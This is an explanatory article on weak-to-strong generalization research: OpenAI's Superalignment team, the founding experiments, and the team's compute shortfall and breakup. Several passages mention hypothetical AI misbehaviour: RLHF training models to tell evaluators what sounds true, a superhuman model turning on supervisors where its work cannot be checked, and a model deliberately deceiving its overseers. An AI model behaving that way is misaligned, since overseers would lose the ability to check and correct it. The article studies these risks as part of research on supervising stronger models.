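# Weak-to-strong generalization research after the end of OpenAI's Superalignment team

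## Background: supervising a model that is smarter than its supervisor

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable AI model learns from the labels of a less capable one and outperforms it. OpenAI's Superalignment team introduced the term in December 2023. The team wanted to know how people could keep control of AI systems smarter than themselves. No such systems existed, so it proposed studying small models supervising large ones in the meantime. In May 2024, both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI folded the team into its wider research, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Fortune (2024).

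The answer depends on what the idea was for, and that goes back to the way companies turn a language model into an assistant.

### Training on human judgments

A language model starts out as a *base model*, trained only to predict the next word in a very large body of text. It can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions. The usual remedy is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good answers, and fine-tuned its GPT-3 model on these examples (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset). The contractors then ranked alternative answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A second network, the *reward model*, learned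 from these rankings to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, the fine-tuned model answered about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the training algorithm adjusted the fine-tuned model towards higher scores.

In that last stage, the contractors' preferences reach the assistant only through the reward model, and no person judges the answers. The method therefore depends heavily on whether the contractors could tell a good answer from a bad one. For InstructGPT they mostly could, and the method worked well. They preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

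*Weak to Strong Generalization*, a talk by Burns and Izmailov (2024) on the team's work, describes a simple case in which supervision works. An assistant writes a short program and explains that it multiplies numbers by two. Anyone who programs can see that this is true and reward the answer, or mark it down if the assistant says "by four" instead. The field's founding paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), considers an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Human reviewers can't tell whether that code does what the user wanted, whether the assistant describes it honestly, or whether it is safe to run.

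When evaluators can no longer check a model's answers, their rankings become biased as well as noisier. Jan Leike, who co-led the Superalignment team, explained why in the podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (Filan, 2023). People rank an answer higher when it sounds true to them, so RLHF trains a model to tell people what they already believe. If the evaluator can check the answers, those that sound right are mostly right, but otherwise nothing in the training separates the two. Leike thought RLHF "just won't scale" because it assumes that humans understand in detail what the system is doing.

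Part of the million-line example has since come true. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how an OpenAI team, at first of three engineers, built a software product of about a million lines in five months, with all of the code written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Agents also did most of the reviewing, and human review of each change was optional. The main limit on the work became how much quality checking people could do. Lopopolo described a shortage of human time and attention for checking that much code, but the engineers could still tell whether the product worked. Code that an expert could not understand even with unlimited time is a harder case, and one software team's experience does not settle how soon it will arrive.

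### A small model in place of the human

Researchers had trouble studying this problem because superhuman models did not yet exist. Burns and colleagues thought most earlier work either kept to theory and toy problems or studied humans supervising existing models, which were still weaker than their supervisors. In his talk *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, days before the paper came out, Burns added that even with a superhuman model, nobody would know how to measure whether it was aligned, meaning whether it did what people intended.

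The team got around this with an analogy. A small language model supervising a large one is like a human supervising a superhuman model, in that a weak supervisor oversees a stronger system, and researchers can run that experiment now. The founding paper used models at the level of GPT-2, from 2019, to supervise GPT-4. The experimenter has the correct answers but withholds them from the large model during training, then uses them to measure how well the training worked.

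The experiment has three stages. First, a small model learns a task from correct labels and becomes the *weak supervisor*. It then labels a fresh set of examples, and some of its labels are wrong. Second, a large model trains on those labels alone; this is the *strong student*. Third, a separate copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score is the *strong ceiling*, an estimate of the best the large model can do on the task. The main measure is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling that the student covers:

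$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

Suppose the task consists of yes-or-no questions and the scores come out as follows.

| Model | Labels it trained on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | correct | 60% |
| Strong student | the weak supervisor's | 75% |
| Strong ceiling | correct | 90% |

The student gained 15 points of a possible 30, so the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that did no better than its supervisor would score 0, and one that matched the ceiling would score 1. The figures are invented but plausible, since Burns and Izmailov gave about 62% for a GPT-2-level supervisor and 90% for GPT-4 in their talk.

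A PGR of 1 means that the student does as well as it would have done with correct labels, not that it is perfect. In the example, it would still get one question in ten wrong. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor. It is unstable when the supervisor's accuracy is close to the ceiling. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling at 65%, a one-point error in measuring the student's accuracy shifts the PGR by 0.2. The PGR can't be calculated for tasks that humans cannot evaluate, which are the tasks this research is meant to address, because there are no correct labels for setting the ceiling.

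### Elicitation and teaching

There is a good argument that a student should not do better than the labels it learns from. Ordinary training penalises the student for every departure from the weak labels. With unlimited data and perfect optimisation, as noted in the February 2024 talk, the student would reproduce its supervisor's predictions, including the mistakes, and the PGR would be 0.

Weak supervision might still work if the large model picked up the relevant knowledge during pretraining. A supervisor that is right 60% of the time cannot teach the answers to hard questions, but its labels would only have to indicate which task to apply that knowledge to. Researchers call this *elicitation*, getting a model to use an ability it already has rather than teaching it a new one. Burns and colleagues reasoned that a model able to write complicated code should also have some internal representation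 of whether the code follows the user's instructions. Leike made the general point about human values, telling Filan that he did not expect a very capable model to misunderstand what people want. He thought the difficulty would be getting it to act on that understanding.

Both arguments are partly right, and experiments are needed to determine which matters more in a given case. In the founding paper, Burns and colleagues also gave two reasons why experiments with small supervisors might overstate how well the method works. The first is *imitation saliency*. A future model that has read most of what humans have written will probably be very good at predicting human judgments, including errors, so it could fit the labels by copying its supervisor more easily than GPT-4 can with a GPT-2-level supervisor. The second is *pretraining leakage*. Today's large models have read many human answers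 to the kinds of questions in the tests, so human-level performance may be easy to elicit. Superhuman knowledge might be harder to elicit because the training data would contain no such examples of it.

### Improving the supervision instead

An older approach to the same problem, *scalable oversight*, improves the labels rather than changing how the student learns from them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used the term for a problem of limited budget, in which an agent might be properly evaluated on only a small fraction of its attempts and have to rely on more easily obtained approximations for the rest. By 2023 the term had a more specific meaning, and Leike defined it for Filan as a collection of techniques that use AI "to assist human evaluation on difficult tasks". In debate, for example, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a human judges. In other methods, one model critiques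 another's output or breaks a large task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Many of these methods rely on the assumption that judging a piece of work is easier than producing it.

Experiments on scalable oversight predate those on weak-to-strong generalization. In a *sandwiching* experiment, non-experts try to get good results from a model that knows more about a subject than they do, and researchers judge those results against the standard set by experts, who know more than the model. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) found that letting people question a model in conversation worked imperfectly but surprisingly well on two hard question-answering tasks. Burns and colleagues acknowledged that sandwiching resembles their own setup, which uses weak and strong models in place of non-experts and experts.

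In the example of the million lines of code, a scalable-oversight researcher would give the human reviewer a second model that points out bugs, so that the reviewer's verdicts improve. A researcher working on weak-to-strong generalization would accept that the verdicts are poor and look for a way to train on them that still produces a model with better judgment than the reviewer. A researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as Ansh described these as two independent approaches to one problem and argued that people should mix them freely and compare each against the other. Ansh also gave a practical reason why the two had not been combined. Scalable oversight needs a weak model that can follow instructions, but generalization is most interesting when the gap between the two models is wide, and a GPT-2-level supervisor is far too weak to take part in a debate.

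Leike also expected to use both approaches. One combination he suggested in his essay *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight* was to collect preferences from humans with AI assistance, then use weak-to-strong methods to train a reward model on them. He disliked that using weak-to-strong generalization on tasks nobody can check requires a "leap of faith on generalization". A superhuman model could be expected to notice where humans can no longer check its work, and that would be a natural point for it to turn on its supervisors. He still thought the method could be valuable as a cross-check on models trained in other ways. Ansh similarly did not see how anyone could become confident that weak-to-strong techniques would work on a model that was deliberately deceiving its overseers.

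Usage has since loosened. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) used "scalable oversight" for the entire field of aligning smarter-than-human models. Its test case within that field was *weak-to-strong supervision*, the problem of drawing out a strong model's full ability with only a weaker supervisor. This problem is broader than weak-to-strong generalization, because a method that ignored most of the weak labels could still solve it.

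### What the team was trying to build

OpenAI announced the Superalignment team in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Leike, then OpenAI's head of alignment, and Ilya Sutskever, its cofounder and chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI gave them four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence, by which it meant AI vastly smarter than humans. It also promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then.

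The team planned to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a very large scale, rather than solve the problem directly. Leike told Filan that AI would take over the research gradually, task by task. Some tasks were ordinary machine-learning work, such as implementing an experiment and reading the results. Others, such as deciding which experiment was worth running, were specific to alignment, and he saw automating those as his team's job. With 99% or 99.9% of the tasks automated, research output might grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold.

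For this to be safe, the automated researcher had to be aligned first, and weak-to-strong generalization was meant to help with that. Burns and colleagues expected the first such system to already be superhuman in important respects, so RLHF would probably not be enough. The July announcement had listed two sources of a training signal for work that humans find hard to evaluate: scalable oversight, and an understanding of how models generalize from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. Collin Burns led the effort on the second, and Leike credited him with the weak-to-strong idea. Leike's rough guess was that the methods only had to work for models with up to 10,000 times the effective training compute of a human-level model, whereas superintelligence might mean a factor of more than ten billion. The automated researchers would have to work out how to align models beyond that range.

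Filan objected that a system able to do original alignment research would have to be creative, good at planning and well informed about how AI systems go wrong, which sounds dangerous in itself. He asked what would be left for such a system to solve if the team could already align it. Leike answered that the order in which models acquire these skills was an empirical question, and that a system could be very useful on small, well-defined tasks without having long-term goals of its own. Filan was not quite satisfied, since deciding what to do next seems to require a view of the whole project. Leike replied that humans could supply that context in the prompt. That answer fits the early stages of the handover better than the last ones, when by his own account humans would do hardly any of the work. The founding paper listed as an assumption that base models would not be deceptive from the outset.

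The team lasted less than one of its planned four years. Its research question, experimental setup, people and resources could each outlast it, though not necessarily together. Anyone can study whether weak supervision can bring out a strong model's full ability. The experimental setup, with its student, ceiling and PGR, works with any two models of unequal ability, and OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) announced the release of code for it along with the paper. Burns and two of his co-authors, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, were among the departures from OpenAI that Fortune (2024) listed that August. Researchers who leave can continue the work elsewhere or drop it. The resources are the hardest to move, because computing power and unreleased base models stay with the company that owns them.

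## December 2023: the founding experiments and their numbers

Burns and colleagues ran their main experiments on unreleased OpenAI base models. These shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data and came in many sizes, up to GPT-4 itself. The largest took about ten million times as much compute to pretrain as the smallest. The family did not include GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so a "GPT-2-level" supervisor is a small model from the family with roughly GPT-2's ability.

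### The tasks

Most of the tasks came from natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with text. The team converted 22 public datasets, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of tweets, into yes-or-no questions. For example, they split each multiple-choice science question into separate items, each pairing the question with one candidate answer, and the model had to judge whether that answer was correct. The team balanced the two labels so that guessing scored 50%. They trained the supervisor on half of each dataset and then used it to label the other half. Its labels were probabilities, so they also showed how confident it was.

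The chess task used puzzles from lichess.org. The model received the moves leading up to a position and had to write out the best next move. This was the only task in which the model produced an answer instead of choosing one. The supervisor trained on 50,000 puzzles and labelled another 50,000 for the student. All the models already had some chess ability because their pretraining data included games between fairly strong players.

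The last task was reward modelling, which means predicting which of two replies a human labeller had preferred. It used the data OpenAI had used to train ChatGPT's reward models. This task is the closest of the three to RLHF as companies practise it, and Burns told an audience that it was arguably the one to care about more. The team measured only the reward models' accuracy and did not train an assistant with them.

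While developing their methods, the researchers often checked results against the correct answers, which can make a method look better than it is. As a safeguard, they kept GPT-4 and about half of the NLP datasets out of this process until the end.

### Training on weak labels alone

The simplest method, which Burns and colleagues called naive fine-tuning, is to fine-tune the student on the weak labels without any adjustment. The student beat its supervisor in almost every pairing, but the margins differed greatly across the three settings.

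| Setting | PGR with naive fine-tuning | As the student grew |
|---|---|---|
| NLP | above 20% even across very wide gaps, often above 50% for the largest students | PGR rose |
| Chess | near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to more than 40% across small gaps | PGR fell |
| Reward modelling | about 10%, almost never above 20% | little change |

The right-hand column matters most for the problem that motivated the work, because the gap between human supervisors and models would widen as models became more capable. Results differed across the three settings. The NLP trend is encouraging, but in chess a fixed supervisor recovered less of what a student could do as the student grew, and in reward modelling recovery was poor at every size. All the reward-model accuracies lay between roughly 60% and 72%, so a PGR of 10% amounted to about one percentage point of accuracy at most.

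In December 2023, Burns and colleagues concluded that weak human supervision, used naively, would not be enough to align superhuman models, and that naive RLHF would "likely scale poorly" to them. The conference version, published in July 2024 after the team closed, replaced "will likely" with "may". The weaker wording fits the evidence better because the claim about RLHF rests mainly on one company's preference data and on small differences in accuracy.

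PGR compares the student with its supervisor, so it doesn't show how well the student would have done without the weak labels. In chess, training on labels from much weaker supervisors left some students worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. At a preview talk days before the paper came out, someone in the audience asked whether ignoring the weak supervision would have worked better. Burns replied that prompting alone was competitive for the very largest models but much worse for smaller ones.

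The paper compares prompting with fine-tuning in more detail on seven of the NLP tasks. With five correctly labeled examples in the prompt, the largest models did about as well on many tasks as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. When the examples had weak labels instead, prompting matched or beat naive fine-tuning for the largest students. A few examples were evidently enough to elicit much of GPT-4's ability on these tasks. That is encouraging for elicitation, but it also makes the NLP tasks a less demanding test than the enormous difference in compute between the weak and strong models suggests.

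### Bootstrapping through intermediate models

Weak-to-strong training on chess puzzles worked well when the gap in model size was small and badly when it was large, so the team tried crossing a large gap in small steps. A small model labelled puzzles for a slightly larger one, which then labelled fresh puzzles for an even larger one. Each chain had two intermediate models before the final student. Alignment researchers had discussed this idea, known as *bootstrapping*, for years, usually imagining one slightly superhuman model helping to align the next.

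With bootstrapping, accuracy in chess kept rising with the size of the student, whereas with naive fine-tuning it had levelled off as the gap widened. In preliminary tests, however, bootstrapping brought only small gains on the NLP tasks and none in reward modelling. Burns and colleagues thought this made sense because a wide gap had not lowered the PGR in those settings, so smaller steps could help little. They did not expect simple bootstrapping to be enough for models much smarter than their supervisors. In the conference version, they also asked whether long chains might cause model collapse, a deterioration that can occur when models train on the output of other models.

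### The auxiliary confidence loss

The most successful remedy changed what the student was rewarded for. Ordinary training minimises a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the labels. Burns and colleagues added a second term that measures how far the student's predictions are from its own best guess:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = (1-\alpha)\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), f_w(x)\big) + \alpha\cdot \text{CE}\big(f(x), \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

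Here $x$ is a question, $f(x)$ is the probability the student gives to "yes", and $f_w(x)$ is the probability the weak supervisor gives. The student's prediction converted to a yes-or-no answer is $\hat{f}_t(x)$, which is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE is cross-entropy, the standard penalty for a mismatch between a prediction and a target, which grows steeply when a prediction is confident and wrong. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own answer counts.

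The same loss can be written with a single blended target:

$$L_{\text{conf}}(f) = \text{CE}\big(f(x),\ (1-\alpha)\cdot f_w(x) + \alpha\cdot \hat{f}_t(x)\big)$$

If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student leans towards "yes", naive training would pull the student down towards 0.3. With $\alpha$ at 0.75, the target becomes 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, and the student becomes more confident in its disagreement. If the student had leaned towards "no", the target would have been 0.075.

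The team raised $\alpha$ gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so at the start the student learned only from the weak labels. The final value was 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The team set the threshold separately for each batch so that exactly half the examples counted as "yes". This gave the student the outside information that the two answers were equally common. Burns and colleagues reported that the balancing made little difference in most cases but a large difference in a few. Balancing is practical only when there are few possible answers, so this version of the loss does not suit an assistant that writes free text.

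With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the NLP tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The apparent gain depends on the pairing of supervisor and student. For a GPT-2-level supervisor and GPT-4, the paper's introduction gives a naive PGR of about half. In OpenAI's announcement, Burns and colleagues said the resulting model typically performed between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. In the February 2024 talk, Izmailov explained that on some datasets a supervisor with about 60% accuracy produced a student with almost 90%.

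The method did slightly worse than naive fine-tuning when the student was small, and according to Izmailov it lowered performance on two or three of the 22 datasets. These tended to be datasets on which larger models did not reliably improve even with correct labels. That fits how the loss works, since it reinforces the student's existing predictions, which helps only if they are mostly right. The method did not help in reward modelling. *weak to strong*, a later test on openly available models by the nonprofit research group EleutherAI, found that only a version of this loss, among the changes it tried, possibly gave consistent gains.

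### Generative fine-tuning for reward models

Burns and colleagues suggested that reward modelling was so much harder because a base model may not readily represent which reply a person would prefer. It has learned to continue text, and comparing two replies to a chatbot user is an unusual task for it.

They therefore trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations before it saw any weak labels. This *generative fine-tuning* used both good and bad replies, with the human ratings removed, to make the subject matter more prominent inside the model without revealing which replies people liked. The extra training also helped models that learned from correct labels, so the team applied it to the strong ceiling model too. The PGR still rose by about 10 to 20 percentage points when measured against this higher ceiling.

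The gain may be partly an artefact, because some of the replies came from humans or stronger models. The student may have learned what good replies look like from examples that no weak supervisor could provide. Burns and colleagues acknowledged this and left the obvious control, using only replies written by weaker models, for future work.

Many other ideas did not work well in early trials. Training only on the supervisor's most confident labels helped when labels were around 60% accurate, but not at 70% to 80%. Standard ways of limiting how much a model can change during fine-tuning, including dropout, stronger weight decay and low-rank updates, brought no significant improvement. Neither did rephrasing the questions or averaging the model's weights during training. The researchers had not tuned these methods carefully and warned that some might still work.

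### Copying the supervisor's mistakes

A student trained for long enough on labels with consistent mistakes should start to learn the mistakes. The team could see this by testing students against the correct answers during training. Accuracy usually kept rising when the gap between supervisor and student was small, but when the gap was large, it often rose at first and then fell well before the student had been through the data once. The student was learning regularities in the supervisor's errors, since ordinary overfitting, which means memorising particular examples, can hardly explain a decline on a first pass.

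The best time to stop training would have been just before the decline, but finding that point takes correct labels, which the method is supposed to do without. Burns and colleagues used correct labels anyway, as an experiment. Stopping at the ideal point raised the PGR by about 5 points in reward modelling. On the NLP tasks, it raised the PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with the weak labels was highest. In reward modelling, combining ideal stopping with generative fine-tuning brought the PGR to about 30% to 40%, close to the results in the other two settings. This is the paper's best figure for reward modelling, but a real supervisor could not have obtained it this way without the correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later used theory to reach a similar conclusion,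 that a student should avoid excessive training on weak labels.

The researchers also measured how often the student and supervisor gave the same answer. A student that got everything right would agree with a 60%-accurate supervisor on 60% of the questions, so agreement above that level means they share mistakes. After naive fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence loss reduced agreement, mainly on questions the supervisor had got wrong. In a few cases, the student matched the correct answers more often than it matched the labels it was trained on.

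The team was surprised that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did, since a larger model has more capacity to fit any pattern, including mistakes. Burns and colleagues suggested that a pretrained model has trouble fitting the errors of a smaller pretrained model, at least with the limited data used in fine-tuning. Earlier work on *distillation*, in which one model learns to reproduce another's output, had similarly found that models are surprisingly bad at matching each other's predictions even when they have the capacity.

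To test the idea, the team built supervisors whose errors were either easy or impossible to predict. Both student and supervisor were simple classifiers that used the internal features of one mid-sized model as it processed science questions. The supervisor saw only some of the features and the student saw all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it hardly improved on the supervisor's accuracy. When the team replaced the supervisor's errors with random ones at the same rate, the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they instead added random errors to the labels of a supervisor with predictable errors, the student filtered out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, recovering roughly the original supervisor's accuracy.

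Tests on ordinary NLP datasets showed the same pattern. The team corrupted correct labels in several ways while holding the number of errors constant, and the students' results varied widely. Students learned the errors quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to what its student will learn, because the kind of mistake matters a great deal. Human mistakes are rarely random. In Leike's example, people favour answers that sound true, a systematic bias that a model could learn.

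A student trained on weak labels can also have learned more than its answers show. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads an answer off a model's internal activity. The probe averaged 72% on the base model before any fine-tuning. After the model was fine-tuned on weak labels, the same kind of probe reached 78%, noticeably better than the model's own answers. Full fine-tuning on correct labels averaged 82%. Training on partly wrong labels had therefore made the right answers easier to find inside the model, but how to extract them without correct labels for the probe remained unsolved.

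### Right on easy questions, wrong on hard ones

Human supervisors might well be reliable only on easy problems. If so, it could make sense to train the model only on problems people can label correctly and hope it can also solve the harder ones, an approach called *easy-to-hard generalization*. Burns and colleagues tried this as a side experiment.

Chess puzzles suited the purpose because lichess.org rates each one by how hard people find it. The team trained models on correctly labelled easy puzzles, with rating limits between 800 and 1,300, and tested them on all puzzles and on those rated above 2,000. The trained models did better on average than models without fine-tuning, often including on puzzles somewhat harder than any they had trained on. On the hardest puzzles they did no better, or slightly worse.

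Results on the NLP tasks were more encouraging. For these tasks, the team counted a question as easy if even a small model reliably got it right. Large models trained only on easy questions often did well, although adding harder ones generally helped. The researchers did not know whether easy-to-hard generalization or their main setup better modeled the real problem, and they called for a more thorough study.

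### How far the analogy holds

Burns and colleagues acknowledged two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models, *imitation saliency* and *pretraining leakage*, and ran a small test of each.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, but this may be peculiar to using small language models as supervisors, since GPT-4 had no particular training to predict their output. That possibility adds to the worry about imitation saliency, which is that future models will copy human errors more easily.

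In a test that made imitation as easy as possible, the team added a sentence to every NLP question giving the supervisor's answer, then asked for the student's opinion. The student could match its training labels by repeating the supervisor's answer, and it mostly did.

| Method | Average PGR, ordinary questions | Average PGR, supervisor's verdict in the question |
|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
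| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

The confidence loss still produced real gains on several tasks, but the average improvement almost disappeared. This is an extreme case, because in practice no supervisor would include its judgment in the question. But a model that could predict human judgments nearly perfectly would be in much the same position, and how close future models come to that is an empirical question. Copying is also harmful only where the supervisor is wrong. Developers want a model to reproduce human judgments on work that people can judge well.

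To rule out pretraining leakage, in which the pretraining data already contains human answers to similar questions, the team ran an experiment with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students were two DINO models, pretrained on images without labels, each with a linear probe added on top of its features. The team trained the probes on AlexNet's predictions to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories.

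| Student | AlexNet's accuracy | Student trained on AlexNet's labels | Student trained on correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 58% |
| DINO ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 42% |

Weak-to-strong generalization therefore does not require the student to have seen the answers before. The experiment is still far from the case that matters, because people can sort these photographs themselves and the categories are visibly different. As in chess, the more capable student also recovered a smaller share of its performance gap.

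### The problems left open

None of the remedies worked in every setting, and Burns and colleagues presented them as proofs of concept that nobody should deploy. They thought a solution would need experiments closer to the real problem, better methods and a much firmer scientific understanding, and they listed questions for other researchers to take up:

- Fix the two known differences from the real problem and look for others. One check would be to have people, such as third-grade children, supervise the strongest models and see whether the results look similar.
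- Move from yes-or-no questions to complicated tasks in which the model writes its own answer.
- Train an assistant against a weakly supervised reward model. A reward model can be accurate on a fixed test and still fail once another model is optimising for its approval.
- Find methods based on properties that researchers can measure without correct answers. The student's answers should be consistent with each other, for example, and eliciting them should not require large changes to the model.
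- Explain why reward modelling went so much worse than the NLP tasks, and what makes a concept easy or hard to elicit.
- Work out how different kinds of supervisor error affect the student, and whether results at one scale predict results at a much larger one.
- Estimate how well a student has generalized when there are no correct labels to test it on.

Even with good answers to all of these questions, the team's wider plan would still have depended on assumptions. Burns and colleagues assumed that base models would not deceive, that a superhuman model would have a concept such as honesty in a form people would endorse, and that the concept would survive being optimised against. They also assumed that AI would improve gradually enough for moderately superhuman models to finish the work, which might mean a gap of no more than four orders of magnitude in effective compute, and that nobody would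 have to settle the philosophy of human values first. They did not consider these assumptions safe by default and wanted researchers to test them.

A listener at the preview talk had also asked about the last item on the list, how to judge a student without correct labels. Burns thought an estimate might still be possible. There would be a reason to trust the model if only one way of generalizing fitted everything it had learned from its supervisor, but people probably should not trust it if several fitted equally well and gave very different answers. He called this mostly future work.

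## July 2023 to August 2024: the team's resources, its dissolution and where its members went

The founding experiments used a family of unreleased models, and several of the questions they left open needed work on a larger scale. Such work takes computing power, or *compute*, which in practice means time on specialised chips called graphics processing units (GPUs). OpenAI had publicly promised a great deal of compute.

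### The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's compute

In the July 2023 announcement, OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" for work on aligning superintelligence. Leike called this "not a small amount" on Twitter, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). He also said that most of OpenAI's earlier alignment team had joined the new one.

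OpenAI pledged a fifth of the compute it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company acquired more chips. If OpenAI doubled its compute, for instance, the pledge would cover only a tenth of it.

It was also unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but pledged the compute to the problem as a whole and expected many other teams to contribute. Most later reports treated the 20% as a promise to the team. On a looser reading, OpenAI could have counted compute used for alignment work elsewhere in the company toward the 20%.

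The biggest uncertainty was the schedule. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, quoted a source who said nobody ever told the team how to calculate the figure. The source gave three possible readings. If the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, the readings would come to roughly this:

| Reading of the pledge | Each of the first three years | Fourth year | Total |
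|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| 5% every year | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| 1% or 2% a year at first, the rest at the end | 1–2 | 14–17 | 20 |

The most generous reading provides four times as much compute as either of the other two. In the first year, when the team existed, it provides at least ten times as much as the reading that leaves most of the compute until the end.

### What the team received

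About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The team got a much smaller amount through the company's ordinary budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers who needed more between budget meetings could ask for "flex" compute, which was extra GPU capacity for new projects. The sources said OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment.

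In April 2026, the New Yorker published an investigation of OpenAI that gave a more specific figure. According to a summary by Tech Brew, the magazine reported that the team had received only around 1% to 2% of the company's compute, on its oldest hardware. That would be at most a tenth of the headline figure. It would also fit the early years of the schedule that left most of the compute until the end, so OpenAI could in principle have argued that it was still keeping its promise. But OpenAI dissolved the team long before the fourth year.

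Kahn's sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage began. Five of them said access to compute got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, then reinstated him within days. Sutskever had voted to fire Altman. The sources thought Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough political capital to win arguments over compute, and the team lost him. Another source disputed this account and said the team had been short of compute from the start.

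These accounts are compatible if the team was always short of compute and the shortage worsened after November. But they suggest different explanations. A shortage that began with the board crisis could have resulted from Sutskever's fall from favour. If the shortage existed from the beginning, OpenAI had probably never budgeted for the pledge, even while one of the team's leaders was its chief scientist.

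All of Kahn's sources were anonymous. They said they feared losing their jobs, their equity in the company or both. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former employees who criticised it, though Altman said he had not known about that provision and that OpenAI had never enforced it. People close to the team might also be inclined to take its side in a budget dispute. However, the sources agreed on the main point, and Leike backed part of it under his own name, writing that "sometimes we were struggling for compute". His statement is milder than the anonymous accounts but consistent with them.

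The shortage's effect on weak-to-strong generalization research in particular is less clear. The team completed the field's founding paper during this period. The experiments mostly fine-tuned models that OpenAI had already pretrained, and fine-tuning needs only a small fraction of the compute that pretraining does. One source told Kahn that the lack of compute had stymied the team's "more ambitious ideas", without saying which ones. They may have included larger weak-to-strong experiments or belonged to the team's other projects.

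### Ten million dollars for outside researchers

In December 2023, when the founding paper appeared, OpenAI also announced a $10 million programme to fund researchers elsewhere, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. OpenAI's *Superalignment Fast Grants* listed weak-to-strong generalization first among the research directions the company particularly wanted to fund, ahead of interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and scalable oversight.

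Academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers could apply for grants of $100,000 to $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year, $150,000 fellowship, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised them an answer within four weeks of the deadline.

OpenAI set few conditions for the grants. In its answers to applicants' questions, it asked grantees for a short email every quarter and expected them to make their results public at the end. It hoped to pay students their compute money directly, so that the students rather than their universities would decide how to use it. It also planned to invite grantees to a shared Slack workspace with its own researchers and to hold office hours. If the fellowship went well, OpenAI hoped to continue it beyond the first year.

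OpenAI did not say in the announcement how much of the $10 million was its own. When Yadav posted the news on the Effective Altruism Forum, a commenter wrote, without giving a source, that at least half came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organisation, and that OpenAI was publicising and administering the programme.

The programme's effect on weak-to-strong research is unclear, because it depends on how much of the money went there rather than to the other directions on the list. The grants could at least keep the research going outside OpenAI, but they were a poor substitute for the team's own resources. A student with $75,000 could buy some computing time but would still lack access to an unreleased family of GPT-4 models.

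The programme also relied on people who would soon leave OpenAI. The company credited 18 people with contributing to the announcement, including five who co-wrote the founding paper: Burns, Izmailov, Leike, Sutskever and Leopold Aschenbrenner. All five had left by the end of August 2024, as had another contributor, William Saunders. Grant winners hoping to discuss weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI's office hours would have found few of the people who had worked on it.

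### From the board crisis to the dissolution

Sutskever publicly regretted his part in Altman's dismissal and gave up his board seat when Altman returned in late November 2023. According to Metz (2024), in *Key player in on-again, off-again ouster of OpenAI CEO Sam Altman*, the company was still discussing how Sutskever could continue his work there.

Sutskever never came back to work, according to Kahn. According to some reports, he led the team remotely, but people familiar with its work told Kahn that he had no access to it and no part in directing it after Thanksgiving. The team had started in early July, so it had both leaders for less than five months and then only Leike for nearly six. The founding paper came out while Leike was leading alone, and it still listed Sutskever as an author.

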